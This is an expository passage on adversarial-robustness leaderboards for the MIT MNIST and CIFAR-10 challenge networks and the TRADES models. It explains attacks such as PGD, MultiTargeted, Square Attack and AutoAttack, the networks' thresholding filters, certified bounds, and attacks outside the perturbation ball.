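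The method was too slow for defenders to use easily in adversarial training. Wang and colleagues took about 15.5 hours to train a small network to 80% estimated robust accuracy against interval attacks, 47 times as long as training against PGD.

### One wrong label at a time

Gupta's attack made the largest gain of any outside entry, 77 images. The board lists it as an attack on the logit difference "for optimally chosen target label", meaning that it pushed each digit toward one particular wrong answer. Gowal and colleagues later explained why targeting a particular wrong answer can help.

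PGD often uses the CW loss, which Gowal and colleagues call the margin loss. Take a picture with a single pixel, which the attacker can change by an amount δ between −1 and 1, and a classifier with three labels. Label 0 is correct. The other two trail it by amounts that depend on δ:

- label 1's logit minus label 0's: −1 + 0.8δ
- label 2's logit minus label 0's: −1 − 1.2δ

Label 1 never overtakes the correct label, because its difference is still −0.2 at δ = 1. Label 2 does at δ = −1, where its difference is 0.2. The margin loss uses whichever wrong label has the larger difference, which is label 1 when δ is positive and label 2 when it is negative. An attack that starts at a positive δ therefore climbs to δ = 1 and fails. One random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker who uses one start to target each wrong label always succeeds.

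The MultiTargeted attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 aims separate starts at each of the nine wrong labels, maximizing that label's logit minus the correct one. Gowal and colleagues proved that if a network is linear inside the ball, one start per wrong label is enough to find the worst-case image, because each logit difference is then linear and has no false local maxima. They also drew a million random linear classifiers with three labels. Where an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two starts found one 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% of the time when just one wrong label was within reach. Robust classifiers tend to leave few wrong labels within reach, so the margin loss wastes the most starts on them.

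The proof does not cover deep networks, which are not linear. To see how close to linear they are, Gowal and colleagues collected the gradients of the logits at 100 random points around each of ten test images and checked whether the gradients pointed in only a few directions. The robust CIFAR-10 networks behaved almost linearly, but the MNIST challenge network did not.

On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted reduced the challenge network's accuracy to 44.05%, while tuned PGD with the same computation reduced it to 44.51%. On MNIST, PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. The version of MultiTargeted on the MNIST leaderboard, which scored 88.36%, alternated between the target losses and the margin loss.

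*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) later generalized this result. It compared losses across a set of defended models and found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some of them. Using both losses in a single run always made the attack stronger than using either alone, by about one percentage point on average.

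### A search without gradients

In January 2020 an attack that uses no gradients took first place on the white-box board and held it for a month. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, needed only the scores that the network gives to each label. The method is a random search:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, each brightening or darkening its pixels by the full radius.
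2. Choose a square at a random position and change all its pixels by the full radius, up or down.
3. Keep the change if it shrinks the correct label's lead over the best wrong label. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with new squares, making them smaller as the search goes on.

On MNIST, the search began with squares covering 80% of the image, about 25 by 25 pixels. The schedule halved that area eight times, so the last squares were about 2 by 2.

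Square changes work well against convolutional networks because a change affects a convolutional filter most when it fills the filter's whole window. A 5-by-5 square of changed pixels contains nine 3-by-3 windows, while a single row of 25 changed pixels contains none. On an ordinary classifier of full-size photographs, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random.

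Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to a million queries per MNIST image, in 50 runs of 20,000. This reduced accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 91.47% for SignHunter, an earlier black-box attack. The best white-box result they knew of, 88.13%, was only 12 images lower.

A defense that only hides its gradients has no protection against such a search. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked two other MNIST defenses, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. One run of PGD left these networks with 62.4% and 70.6% accuracy, while one run of Square Attack left them with 6.1% and 2.6%. Square Attack lowered the MIT network's accuracy no further than the best gradient attacks did, so gradient masking cannot account for much of that network's score. Square Attack later became part of AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks for testing defenses.

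### Spreading out the starting points

Random restarts help only if the starting points differ in ways that affect the network. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found that starting points far apart as images produced nearly the same logits. They drew ten random starting points in the ball around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, ran them through a robust network, and measured an average distance of 0.38 between the logits.

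Their remedy, output-diversified initialization, adds a short stage before PGD. The program draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each label, and these numbers set a direction among the logits. If the number for "truck" is 0.9 and the number for "cat" is −0.7, the program changes the picture to raise the truck logit and lower the cat logit. Two such steps are usually enough. PGD then starts from the resulting picture, and the program draws new numbers for each restart. The added stage raised the average distance between the logits to 6.41, compared with 0.43 after two steps of ordinary PGD.

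Tashiro and colleagues compared the method with plain random starts, using 20 restarts and the same total number of steps for each. On the CIFAR-10 challenge network, accuracy was 46.06% under plain random starts and 44.45% under the new method, a difference of 161 images. On MNIST it was 90.31% and 90.21%, a difference of 10 images. With a single restart, the new method sometimes does worse than a plain random start, because the random direction it picks may not help the attack. The gain comes from trying many different directions.

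They suggested that the method has a larger effect on CIFAR-10 because that network has more non-linear layers, which makes distance between images a poorer guide to distance between outputs. This is in some tension with the finding by Gowal and colleagues that the CIFAR-10 network behaves almost linearly close to the test images. The two groups offer plausible but unproven explanations for the same contrast between the datasets.

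On the MNIST board, Tashiro and colleagues lowered the model's accuracy to 88.13% using 1,000 steps and 1,000 restarts. Their attack fooled eight more images than the tuned PGD of Gowal and colleagues, with a little over half the computation.

### The last entries

Four entries appear on the board with little more than a title. Liu's attack, from October 2019, used "quantized gradients", which suggests it rounded the gradient to a few levels instead of keeping only its sign. Zheng's adaptive version of the Distributionally Adversarial Attack gained seven images. Chen Wan's PCROS Attack gained two in October 2020, and Siyuan Yi's Guided Local Attack gained four in August 2021. Nobody improved on Yi's result before Madry and colleagues stopped accepting submissions on May 3, 2022, without giving a reason.

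### The CIFAR-10 board

The copy of the CIFAR-10 page that ends in August 2018 lists four white-box entries by Madry and colleagues and two by Zheng. Later figures come from the attack papers, which all appeared before the MNIST board closed, so they do not show how or when the CIFAR-10 board ended.

| Date | Attack | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 10, 2017 | FGSM, cross-entropy | 55.55% | 4,445 |
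| Dec 10, 2017 | FGSM, CW loss | 54.92% | 4,508 |
| Dec 10, 2017 | 20-step PGD, CW loss | 47.76% | 5,224 |
| Dec 10, 2017 | 20-step PGD, cross-entropy | 47.04% | 5,296 |
| Aug 21, 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% | 5,529 |
| Aug 24, 2018 | 20-step PGD, 10 random starts | 45.21% | 5,479 |
| 2019 | Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack | 44.51% | 5,549 |
| October 2019 (paper) | MultiTargeted, alternating with the margin loss | 44.03% | 5,597 |
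| March 2020 (paper) | PGD with output-diversified initialization | 44.00% | 5,600 |

Restarts again added more errors than new attacks did. Using ten random starts instead of one added 183 errors, and the attacks that followed added 121. Zheng and colleagues' method, which had done so well on MNIST, was hardly better than PGD on CIFAR-10, where the two differed by 11 images in single runs of 100 steps. Zheng and colleagues guessed that photographs are too varied for a batch of test images to represent the whole distribution.

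The Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Gowal and colleagues report that it replaced Zheng's attack at the top of the leaderboard and was then overtaken by MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted fooled the network on 48 more images, the largest improvement on CIFAR-10 after August 2018.

By 2020 the score had nearly stopped moving, but reaching it took far less computation. Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD used 180,000 gradient computations per image to reach 44.51%. Tashiro and colleagues reached 44.45% with 400 and 44.00% with 3,000. Anyone checking a new CIFAR-10 defense could now match the previous year's strongest test in minutes instead of days on the same machine.

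The paper that introduced the two networks reported 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on MNIST, each under its strongest white-box attack. After years of outside attacks on the released networks, the lowest accuracies were 1.8 and 1.3 percentage points below those figures, respectively.

### How far below 88.00% could the true figure be?

Outside entries on the MNIST board added 83 errors in 2018, 47 in 2019, 28 in 2020 (dating the misdated entry to 2020) and 4 in 2021. This steady decline would be expected if the twelfth outside entry was the last because there was little left to find. But the board normally didn't record failed attempts, so the low figure for 2021 could mean that many attackers got stuck or that most had moved on to other models.

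A better test is whether different attacks fool the network on the same images. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If almost all of the second catch is marked, few fish escaped both catches. On MNIST, Gowal and colleagues' PGD caused 1,179 errors and MultiTargeted caused 1,157. These two attacks and their combined attack together caused 1,182. PGD and MultiTargeted must have shared at least 1,154 errors, which gives an estimate of at most 1,179 × 1,157 / 1,154, or about 1,182 errors. By this estimate, the attacks had already found all the errors by October 2019.

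The board reached 1,200 less than two years later. The estimate assumes that the two catches are independent, but these were not, because both attacks were forms of PGD and tended to miss the same images.

Accuracy that levels off under one kind of attack can be badly misleading. Tashiro and colleagues tested six other defended CIFAR-10 networks, and one of them had 59.69% accuracy after a single PGD run and 56.49% after 20 restarts. Its accuracy seemed to be levelling off, but output-diversified starts reduced it to 39.52% with the same computation.

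In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu trained small classifiers on a network's inner layers and attacked those instead of the final output. The resulting images often fooled seven networks with high reported accuracy under PGD. None of the five methods explained above targets the inner layers, so attacks of this kind may remain untried on the MNIST challenge.

Different kinds of attack give similar results on the MNIST challenge network, unlike on the network whose accuracy fell to 39.52%. A long run of plain PGD, a gradient-free search, an attack using slopes computed over whole regions, and an attack from deliberately scattered starting points all left accuracy between 88.1% and 88.5%. This agreement is stronger evidence than the flat curve, because all four methods would have to have the same weakness. It still doesn't set a lower bound on the true accuracy, which could be any amount below 88.00%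 if all four methods miss the same adversarial examples.

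## Why the two models held, and what they did not resist

Years of outside attacks had barely lowered either network's score. Mądry and colleagues attributed the networks' robustness to their training method and size. They also found an odd pattern in the first layer of the MNIST network, and later researchers traced much of that network's strength and some of its weaknesses to the pattern.

### Training against a strong attack

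In adversarial training, the loss is low whenever the training attack fails. The attack may fail because the network labels every picture in the ball correctly, or because the network's gradients have become useless to the attack, and the loss doesn't show which. Useless gradients easily defeat FGSM, but PGD is much harder to defeat this way.

Mądry and colleagues compared the effect of the training images with the effect of size. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of two sizes, one with layers ten times as wide as the other, and measured accuracy under 20 steps of PGD:

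| Training images | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Nearly all the gain in robustness came from the choice of training images. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, widening the network raised accuracy under attack by only 2.1 points, though it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3%. On MNIST, size was more of a precondition, since the smallest networks learned nothing from PGD images.

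Square Attack's results had already made gradient masking an unlikely explanation for the MNIST network's score. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) ran a similar test on their own copy of the network in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. On 1,000 test digits at radius 0.3, PGD with 100 steps and 40 restarts reduced the copy's accuracy to 91.1%, while Boundary Attack++, which uses only the network's predicted labels, reduced it to 98.5%. Gradients were therefore useful to attackers within that radius.

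### Many starts, similar losses

The MIT group had run its attack from 100,000 random starts per image, and the runs ended at separate points with similar losses. Those points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. This suggests a landscape with many separate peaks of about the same height, so an attacker who reaches any one of them has done nearly as well as possible. Mądry and colleagues compared this with cryptography, where a cipher only has to resist attackers with limited computing time, whereas here the attacker is limited to using gradients.

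The clustering cannot by itself explain why the networks held, because it also appeared in ordinary networks, which PGD breaks almost every time. The loss peaks were much lower in the robust networks. The experiment gives limited support for using PGD as the adversary in training, since Wang and colleagues later found digits on which PGD's losses clustered although it had missed every adversarial example.

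### Filters that ignore faint ink

The MNIST network's first layer has 32 filters, each of which reads a small window of pixels. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the public and secret networks, they found that only three filters in each did any real work. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it read one pixel and applied a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh give approximate values for the secret network:

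- A = ReLU(0.6 · (x − 0.3))
- B = ReLU(1.34 · (x − 0.3))
- C = ReLU(0.86 · (x − 0.7))

Here x is the pixel's brightness, and ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The next table shows what the three filters do to single pixels when an attacker uses the full radius of 0.3.

| Pixel | Brightness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, raised by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
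| Dark grey | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark grey, raised by 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.134 | 0 |
| White | 1 | 0.42 | 0.938 | 0.258 |
| White, lowered by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.536 | 0 |

The filters cancel the attack completely on black pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image. Without a threshold, a filter that multiplied brightness by 0.6 would pass on 0.18 from every raised black pixel. If 600 of the 784 pixels were black, that would come to 108, which is the kind of accumulation that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. Changes to grey and white pixels still get through, so the attacker keeps some influence and a usable gradient. (The other 29 filters have very small weights and pass on a little as well.)

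Thresholding alone did not make a network robust. The MIT group built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled those networks on every test image. But Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) got much better results with a simpler version in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, with the cut at 0.5, and trained an ordinary network on the rounded images. An attacker with a radius of 0.3 can then flip only pixels that start between about 0.2 and 0.8. That network kept 64% accuracy under all their L-infinity attacks, compared with 0% for a network without rounding and 88% for the MIT network.

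At radius 0.3 the MIT network beat rounding by 24 points, a large gap, so Schott and colleagues understated the difference when they concluded that it performs "not much better". Their claim fits better with another measure, the smallest change that fools the model on half the images, which was 0.34 for both the network and rounding. The MIT network's accuracy therefore fell from 88% at a radius of 0.3 to 50% at 0.34. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same sharp drop just past the training radius. Such a drop would be expected from filters with a threshold of 0.3, because larger changes start to push black pixels past it.

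CIFAR-10 photographs have far fewer pure black pixels to filter out than MNIST images do, which probably explains part of the difference between the two networks' scores.

### What a proof would add

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, for each image counted as robust, that no perturbation within the allowed radius changes the network's answer. Bound propagation, which Wang and colleagues used to guide an attack, can supply such proofs. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates bounds on the value of every unit, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct label's logit is above the upper bound on every other label's logit, no attack within the radius can succeed on that image.

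The thresholding filters make the first layer easy to bound, since a black pixel raised to any value up to 0.3 still gives exactly 0. Later layers are harder because the range of each unit's values does not show how the units depend on each other. For example, if units u and v always equal the same input between 0 and 1, then u − v is always 0, but their separate ranges only limit it to between −1 and 1. The bounds get looser through the network, so the proof can fail on an image whose classification no attack could change.

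Schott and colleagues' classifier shows how wide the gap can be between a lower bound on robustness and what attacks find. It has one generative model per digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. They estimated that the smallest Euclidean change that could fool it was at least 0.69 on average, while the smallest changes their attacks found had a median of 2.3, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

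Mądry and colleagues described a small worst-case loss as a guarantee, but they estimated that loss with PGD and proved no lower bound for either network. Tramèr and Boneh wrote in 2019 that provable bounds were much weaker than the robustness adversarial training reaches.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes another MNIST network, which Zhang and co-workers published in 2019, with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. A ball of radius 0.3 lies inside one of radius 0.4, so the network's certified accuracy is at least 87% at 0.3 too. That is one point below the 88.00% on the MNIST board, and the challenge network's true accuracy may be lower than 88.00%.

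### Leaving the ball

The MIT group could answer any attack outside the stated radius by pointing out that they had defined robustness relative to a set of allowed changes. They chose the L-infinity ball as that set and called broader measures of visual similarity an important direction for future research. Other passages in the 2017 paper were less careful. The abstract describes a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary", and the paper claims that the MNIST network had "quite good accuracy" even against Euclidean changes of size 4.5.

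Several groups tested the networks with other distances. The L0 distance counts the changed pixels, the L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, and the L2 distance is the Euclidean one. Turning two black pixels white gives an L0 distance of 2, an L1 distance of 2 and an L2 distance of 1.41. This small edit has an L-infinity distance of 1, which is far outside the ball. Raising every pixel by 0.3 gives an L1 distance of 235.2 and an L2 distance of 8.4, but stays inside the ball.

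Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the challenge's limit of 0.3. They used an elastic-net attack, EAD, which looks for the picture x′ that minimizes

c · f(x′) + β · L1(x′, x) + L2(x′, x)²

The term f is small when the attacked network misclassifies the input by a chosen margin, and the other two terms keep the change small. The squared L2 term is smaller when the change is spread thinly over many pixels. It is 0.1 when ten pixels change by 0.1 each, and 1 when one pixel changes by 1. The L1 term is 1 in both cases, so it does not favor spreading the change and allows a few strong changes.

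Sharma and Chen altered 1,000 random test digits to fool three ordinary networks with the same architecture as the MIT network, then tested them on the MIT network. With a moderate margin, EAD fooled it on 94.5% of the digits. The average L1 distance was 34.3, about as much as turning 34 black pixels white. PGD with its radius raised to 0.8 fooled the network on 99.9%, but its average L1 distance was 270.5.

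The group's reply applies to this attack, since the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.97. Sharma and Chen claimed that the changes were visually minimal, but they relied on sample pictures and did not test the claim on human judges. The average L2 distance at that setting was 4.2, and the MIT group had published digits altered by an L2 distance of up to 4 and commented that people would misread them too. At a smaller margin, the average L2 distance fell to 2.6 and the success rate to 39.9%.

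Schott and colleagues searched for the smallest image changes that fooled the released MIT network, using many attacks for each distance measure and keeping the best result for each image. The table compares the MIT network with an ordinary one.

| Distance and limit | Ordinary network, accuracy | MIT network, accuracy | Ordinary network, median change | MIT network, median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
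| L-infinity, 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| L2, 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| L0, 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | 9 pixels | 4 pixels |

Changing four pixels was enough to fool the MIT network on half the digits. To find these pixels, Schott and colleagues scattered black and white dots over the image until the network gave a wrong answer, then returned the changed pixels to their original values one by one for as long as the answer stayed wrong.

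The reply about the ball does not answer the L2 result, because Mądry and colleagues had also made a claim about L2. According to Schott and colleagues, the 2017 paper shows a median L2 change of more than 5, while their Boundary Attack achieved 1.4. At an L2 limit of 1.5, the gradient-based attack closest to PGD left 88% accuracy, and the Boundary Attack, which does not use gradients, left 37%.

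### Why gradients failed in other norms

The thresholding filters explain why the MIT group overestimated the network's L2 robustness. An attacker limited in L2 distance wants to make a few black pixels bright. Raising a black pixel to 0.9 changes filter A's output from 0 to 0.36, but raising it to 0.01 changes nothing. The gradient at a black pixel is therefore zero for all three filters, so it doesn't show PGD which pixels to brighten. This does not matter within the L-infinity ball, because no allowed change to a black pixel reaches the threshold.

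Tramèr and Boneh measured the effect on their retrained copy, with an L2 limit of 2. PGD left accuracy at 78.1%, and the Boundary Attack left it at 14.0%. Combining all their L2 attacks reduced accuracy to 11.3%, little better than an ordinary network's 8.5%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also reports that thresholding filters correlate strongly with weakness to L1 and L2 attacks that use only a network's predictions.

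Tramèr and Boneh tried the obvious fix, training a network on the worst of the L-infinity, L1 and L2 images for each digit. The network learned the same thresholds, resisted L-infinity attacks to some extent, and masked its gradients against L1 and L2 attacks. Its accuracy was 52.4% when the attacker could choose the best of the three kinds of attack for each digit. Networks trained on only L-infinity, L1 or L2 attacks had kept 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy, respectively, against the kind they were trained on. Training on a strong gradient attack can therefore produce gradient masking, which weakens the first explanation for why the two models held. Such training worked for the L-infinity ball on MNIST partly because thresholding is a real defense there.

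Part of the trade-off may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that it is for an artificial task in which the label is +1 or −1. Each picture has one strong pixel, which usually equals the label, and many weak, noisy pixels, each with an average of η times the label, where η is small. An L-infinity attacker who can change every pixel by up to 2η can reverse the sign of all the weak pixels' averages. An L1 attacker who can make changes adding up to 2 can flip the strong pixel.

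After the first attack, a +1 picture has a strong pixel that points to +1 and weak pixels that point to −1. A −1 picture looks the same after the second attack. No classifier can tell the two apart, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. That is an average of at most 50%, which a classifier could get by always giving the same answer. Real images need not behave like this, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar conflict. Tramèr and Boneh trained the wide network at a radius of 4, half the challenge's. It had 71.0% accuracy against L-infinity attacks but 16.4% against L1 attacks whose total change to an image was less than switching eight of its 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255.

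Tramèr and Boneh accepted the MIT group's argument on this point. They wrote that calling the MNIST network overfitted was "somewhat unfair" because it did exactly what the group had trained it to do.

### Small rotations and shifts

An attacker can also leave the perturbation ball by rotating or shifting the image. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels in each direction. They tried 31 angles and 25 shifts, or 775 combinations per image, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. Their networks were similar to the challenge models but not identical.

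| Network | Unaltered | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 98.65% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 80.21% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |

PGD training gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts, and on MNIST it made shifts far more damaging. Gradients again worked poorly for finding damaging transformations. Following the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the shift left the PGD-trained MNIST network with 81.23% accuracy, while trying ten random transformations left it with 51.18%.

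Formally, it is enough to reply that these transformations fall outside the ball, and the defenders had in effect made the criticism themselves, since Tsipras, Schmidt and Mądry worked on both papers. But the stated claim covers little, because a classifier would meet crooked digits even without an attacker. The weakness was easy to repair on MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, and it kept 97.32% accuracy against all 775 combinations.

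Combining the repair with L-infinity training only partly worked. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on L-infinity attacks as well as rotations and shifts, and it kept 83.8% accuracy when the attacker used one kind of attack on each digit. Accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation or shift with a smaller L-infinity change in the same image.

### Digits that change inside the ball

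One criticism applies even to changes within the allowed radius. Everyone who scored the MNIST network assumed that a digit keeps its label when no pixel changes by more than 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption on 100 random test digits. For each one, a program searched MNIST for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the radius. The researchers also made altered versions by hand. They showed the results to people and counted a success when more than 70% agreed on a label other than the original.

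| Radius | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

No unaltered digit changed its label in this test. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an earlier experiment with 40 human judges and a looser rule, which counted a change as successful if the judges' most common answer differed from the original label.

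These hand-made pictures are a problem for the challenge's scoring. If an attacker submitted them, a classifier that read every digit exactly as people do would report the new digits, and the challenge would count those answers as errors. On this sample, such a classifier could score no higher than 74%, well below the MIT network's 88%. The sample is small, but the gap is more than three times the standard error of about four points. Some of the MIT network's score must therefore come from keeping the old label on pictures that most people read differently. The thresholding filters suggest how this happens. A person can see a stroke drawn at a brightness of 0.3, but all three filters output 0 for it.

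The defenders' reply does not apply here, since the pictures obey the challenge's rules. The measured accuracy within the ball is still correct, but it is wrong to assume that resisting every change in the ball is always desirable.

A proof of robustness does not avoid the difficulty either. Zhang and co-workers' network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. When Tramèr and colleagues tested it on digits altered within that radius, it agreed with the human labels on 60% of the pictures generated by a program and 12% of those made by hand. The certificate was valid, but the answer it guaranteed was wrong on many of these pictures. Sharma and Chen had already found that the MIT group's training method failed at 0.4, producing a network with 11.35% accuracy on both altered and unaltered digits, which is the score a network gets by always answering "1".

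Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance that always places pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had such a distance could label a new picture by finding the nearest labeled example. For now the conflict mainly affects MNIST, the only image task on which networks resist large changes. Tramèr and colleagues expect it to appear on other tasks once researchers can train strongly robust networks for them.

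## 2019 to 2021: the TRADES models, and how defenders' claims compared

In 2019 a second group published robust networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and invited attacks on them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained the networks with a new loss called TRADES. Their winning entry in a 2018 competition was based on the same method. The competition drew about 2,000 submissions, and attackers saw only the label each model returned.

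### The TRADES loss

Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images, and their networks lost some accuracy on unaltered ones. Zhang and colleagues wanted to control that cost, so they split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images that the classifier mislabels without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary without leaving the allowed perturbation ball.

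Lowering one part can raise the other. Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between A and B every ε. A classifier that follows the pattern exactly has a natural error of 0%, but an attacker can move any input into the neighboring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers A has a natural error of 50% and a robust error of 50%. (The example counts an input's original label as correct even after it has moved into the next strip, an assumption that Tramèr and colleagues' altered MNIST digits called into question.)

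The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + β · [ maximum over x′ in the ball of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of probabilities for image x, y is the correct label, and L is cross-entropy. The first term is the ordinary training loss on the unaltered image. The second is smallest when the network gives the altered image x′ the same probabilities as the original. The constant β sets the weight of the second term.

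For example, a network with two labels might give a picture of a truck a probability of 0.9 for "truck", which falls to 0.6 on the worst altered copy. The first term is 0.11 and the second is 0.55, so with β = 6 the loss is 3.41. If the probability had stayed at 0.9, the second term would have been 0.33 and the loss 2.06. The MIT group's loss uses only the altered copy and would be 0.51.

The second term does not use the correct label, so a network that confidently calls the truck a plane on both copies does as well on this term as one that gets both right. This also lets trainers compute the term on unlabeled images.

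Zhang and colleagues used PGD to find x′, starting each run from a copy of the original image with a tiny amount of random noise added. At the original image, the two sets of probabilities are equal, so the gradient of the second term is zero and PGD would never move.

They proved, for classifiers with two labels, that a loss of this form limits how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. The proof does not guarantee the accuracy of the published networks, because it uses the exact worst picture in the ball, while training uses the picture a short run of PGD finds. The extension to ten labels is also a heuristic.

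As intended, raising β from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD from 48.90% to 56.43%. The group published the network with β = 6.

### Public weights and two leaderboards

Zhang, Yu and colleagues wrote on their code page, "We welcome various attack methods to attack our defense models," and set no deadline. Anyone could download both networks and the 10,000 test images of each dataset, alter the images, and run a script that measured the accuracy.

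The MNIST radius was 0.3, as in the MIT challenge. The CIFAR-10 radius was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 7.9 on a scale from 0 to 255, slightly smaller than the MIT group's 8. If the network's accuracy fell linearly from 84.92% at radius 0 to about 53% at 0.031, the difference in radius would change accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points.

The table gives the network's accuracy under each attack, in date order. It leaves out six weaker attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10.

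| Date | Submitted by | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | Zhang and colleagues | PGD, 40 steps on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10 | 96.07% | 56.61% |
| Undated | Zhang and colleagues | PGD, 1,000 steps | 95.60% | 56.43% |
| Jun 7, 2019 | Francesco Croce | Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack (FAB) | 93.33% | 53.44% |
| Oct 31, 2019 | Sven Gowal | MultiTargeted | | 53.07% |
| Feb 16, 2020 | Yusuke Tashiro | PGD, output-diversified initialization | | 53.01% |
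| Mar 10, 2020 | Maksym Andriushchenko | Square Attack | 92.58% | |
| Undated | "Initial entry" | AutoAttack | | 53.08% |
| Sep 9, 2020 | Ye Liu | EWR-PGD | 92.52% | 52.95% |
| Dec 14, 2020 | Xiaofeng Mao | CAA | | 52.94% |
| Dec 20, 2020 | Ye Liu | EWR-PGD, second entry | 92.47% | 52.92% |
| Aug 27, 2021 | Hong Lei | ITA | 92.46% | 53.85% |

Outside attacks added 314 errors on MNIST and 351 on CIFAR-10. Croce's entry, the first from outside, accounted for 227 of the MNIST errors and 299 of the CIFAR-10 errors. Zhang and colleagues had tried hard with one kind of attack, PGD, but raising it from 20 steps to 1,000 fooled the CIFAR-10 network on only 18 more images. Croce's FAB, a different kind of attack, found far more errors.

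The weakest attacks barely reduced the network's accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack themselves, the network kept 81.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 28 points more than under the best attack on the leaderboard.

The CIFAR-10 board lists AutoAttack as an initial entry, but Croce and Hein published it in March 2020, well after Zhang and colleagues released the network. It was never the best attack on that board, since MultiTargeted had already fooled the network on one more image. The defenders' own claim is therefore 56.43% accuracy under PGD. A reader who started from AutoAttack's 53.08% would conclude that outside attacks had barely lowered the network's accuracy.

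### AutoAttack

Croce and the other attackers had to choose a loss, a step size and a number of restarts, and a bad choice could make a weak network look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, fixed these choices in advance. AutoAttack runs four attacks on every image and counts the image as an error if any of them succeeds:

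1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps from one start.
2. Auto-PGD on a new loss, with 100 steps toward each of nine wrong labels.
3. FAB, with 100 steps toward each of the same nine labels.
4. Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, with 5,000 queries.

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs, whereas ordinary PGD keeps it fixed. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the radius, to move quickly around the ball, and checks its progress at set points. In a 100-step run, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check. After each halving, it goes back to the best picture found so far.

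The new loss deals with the gradient masking that defeated early tests of defensive distillation. Croce and Hein call it the Difference of Logits Ratio:

DLR = −(correct logit − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

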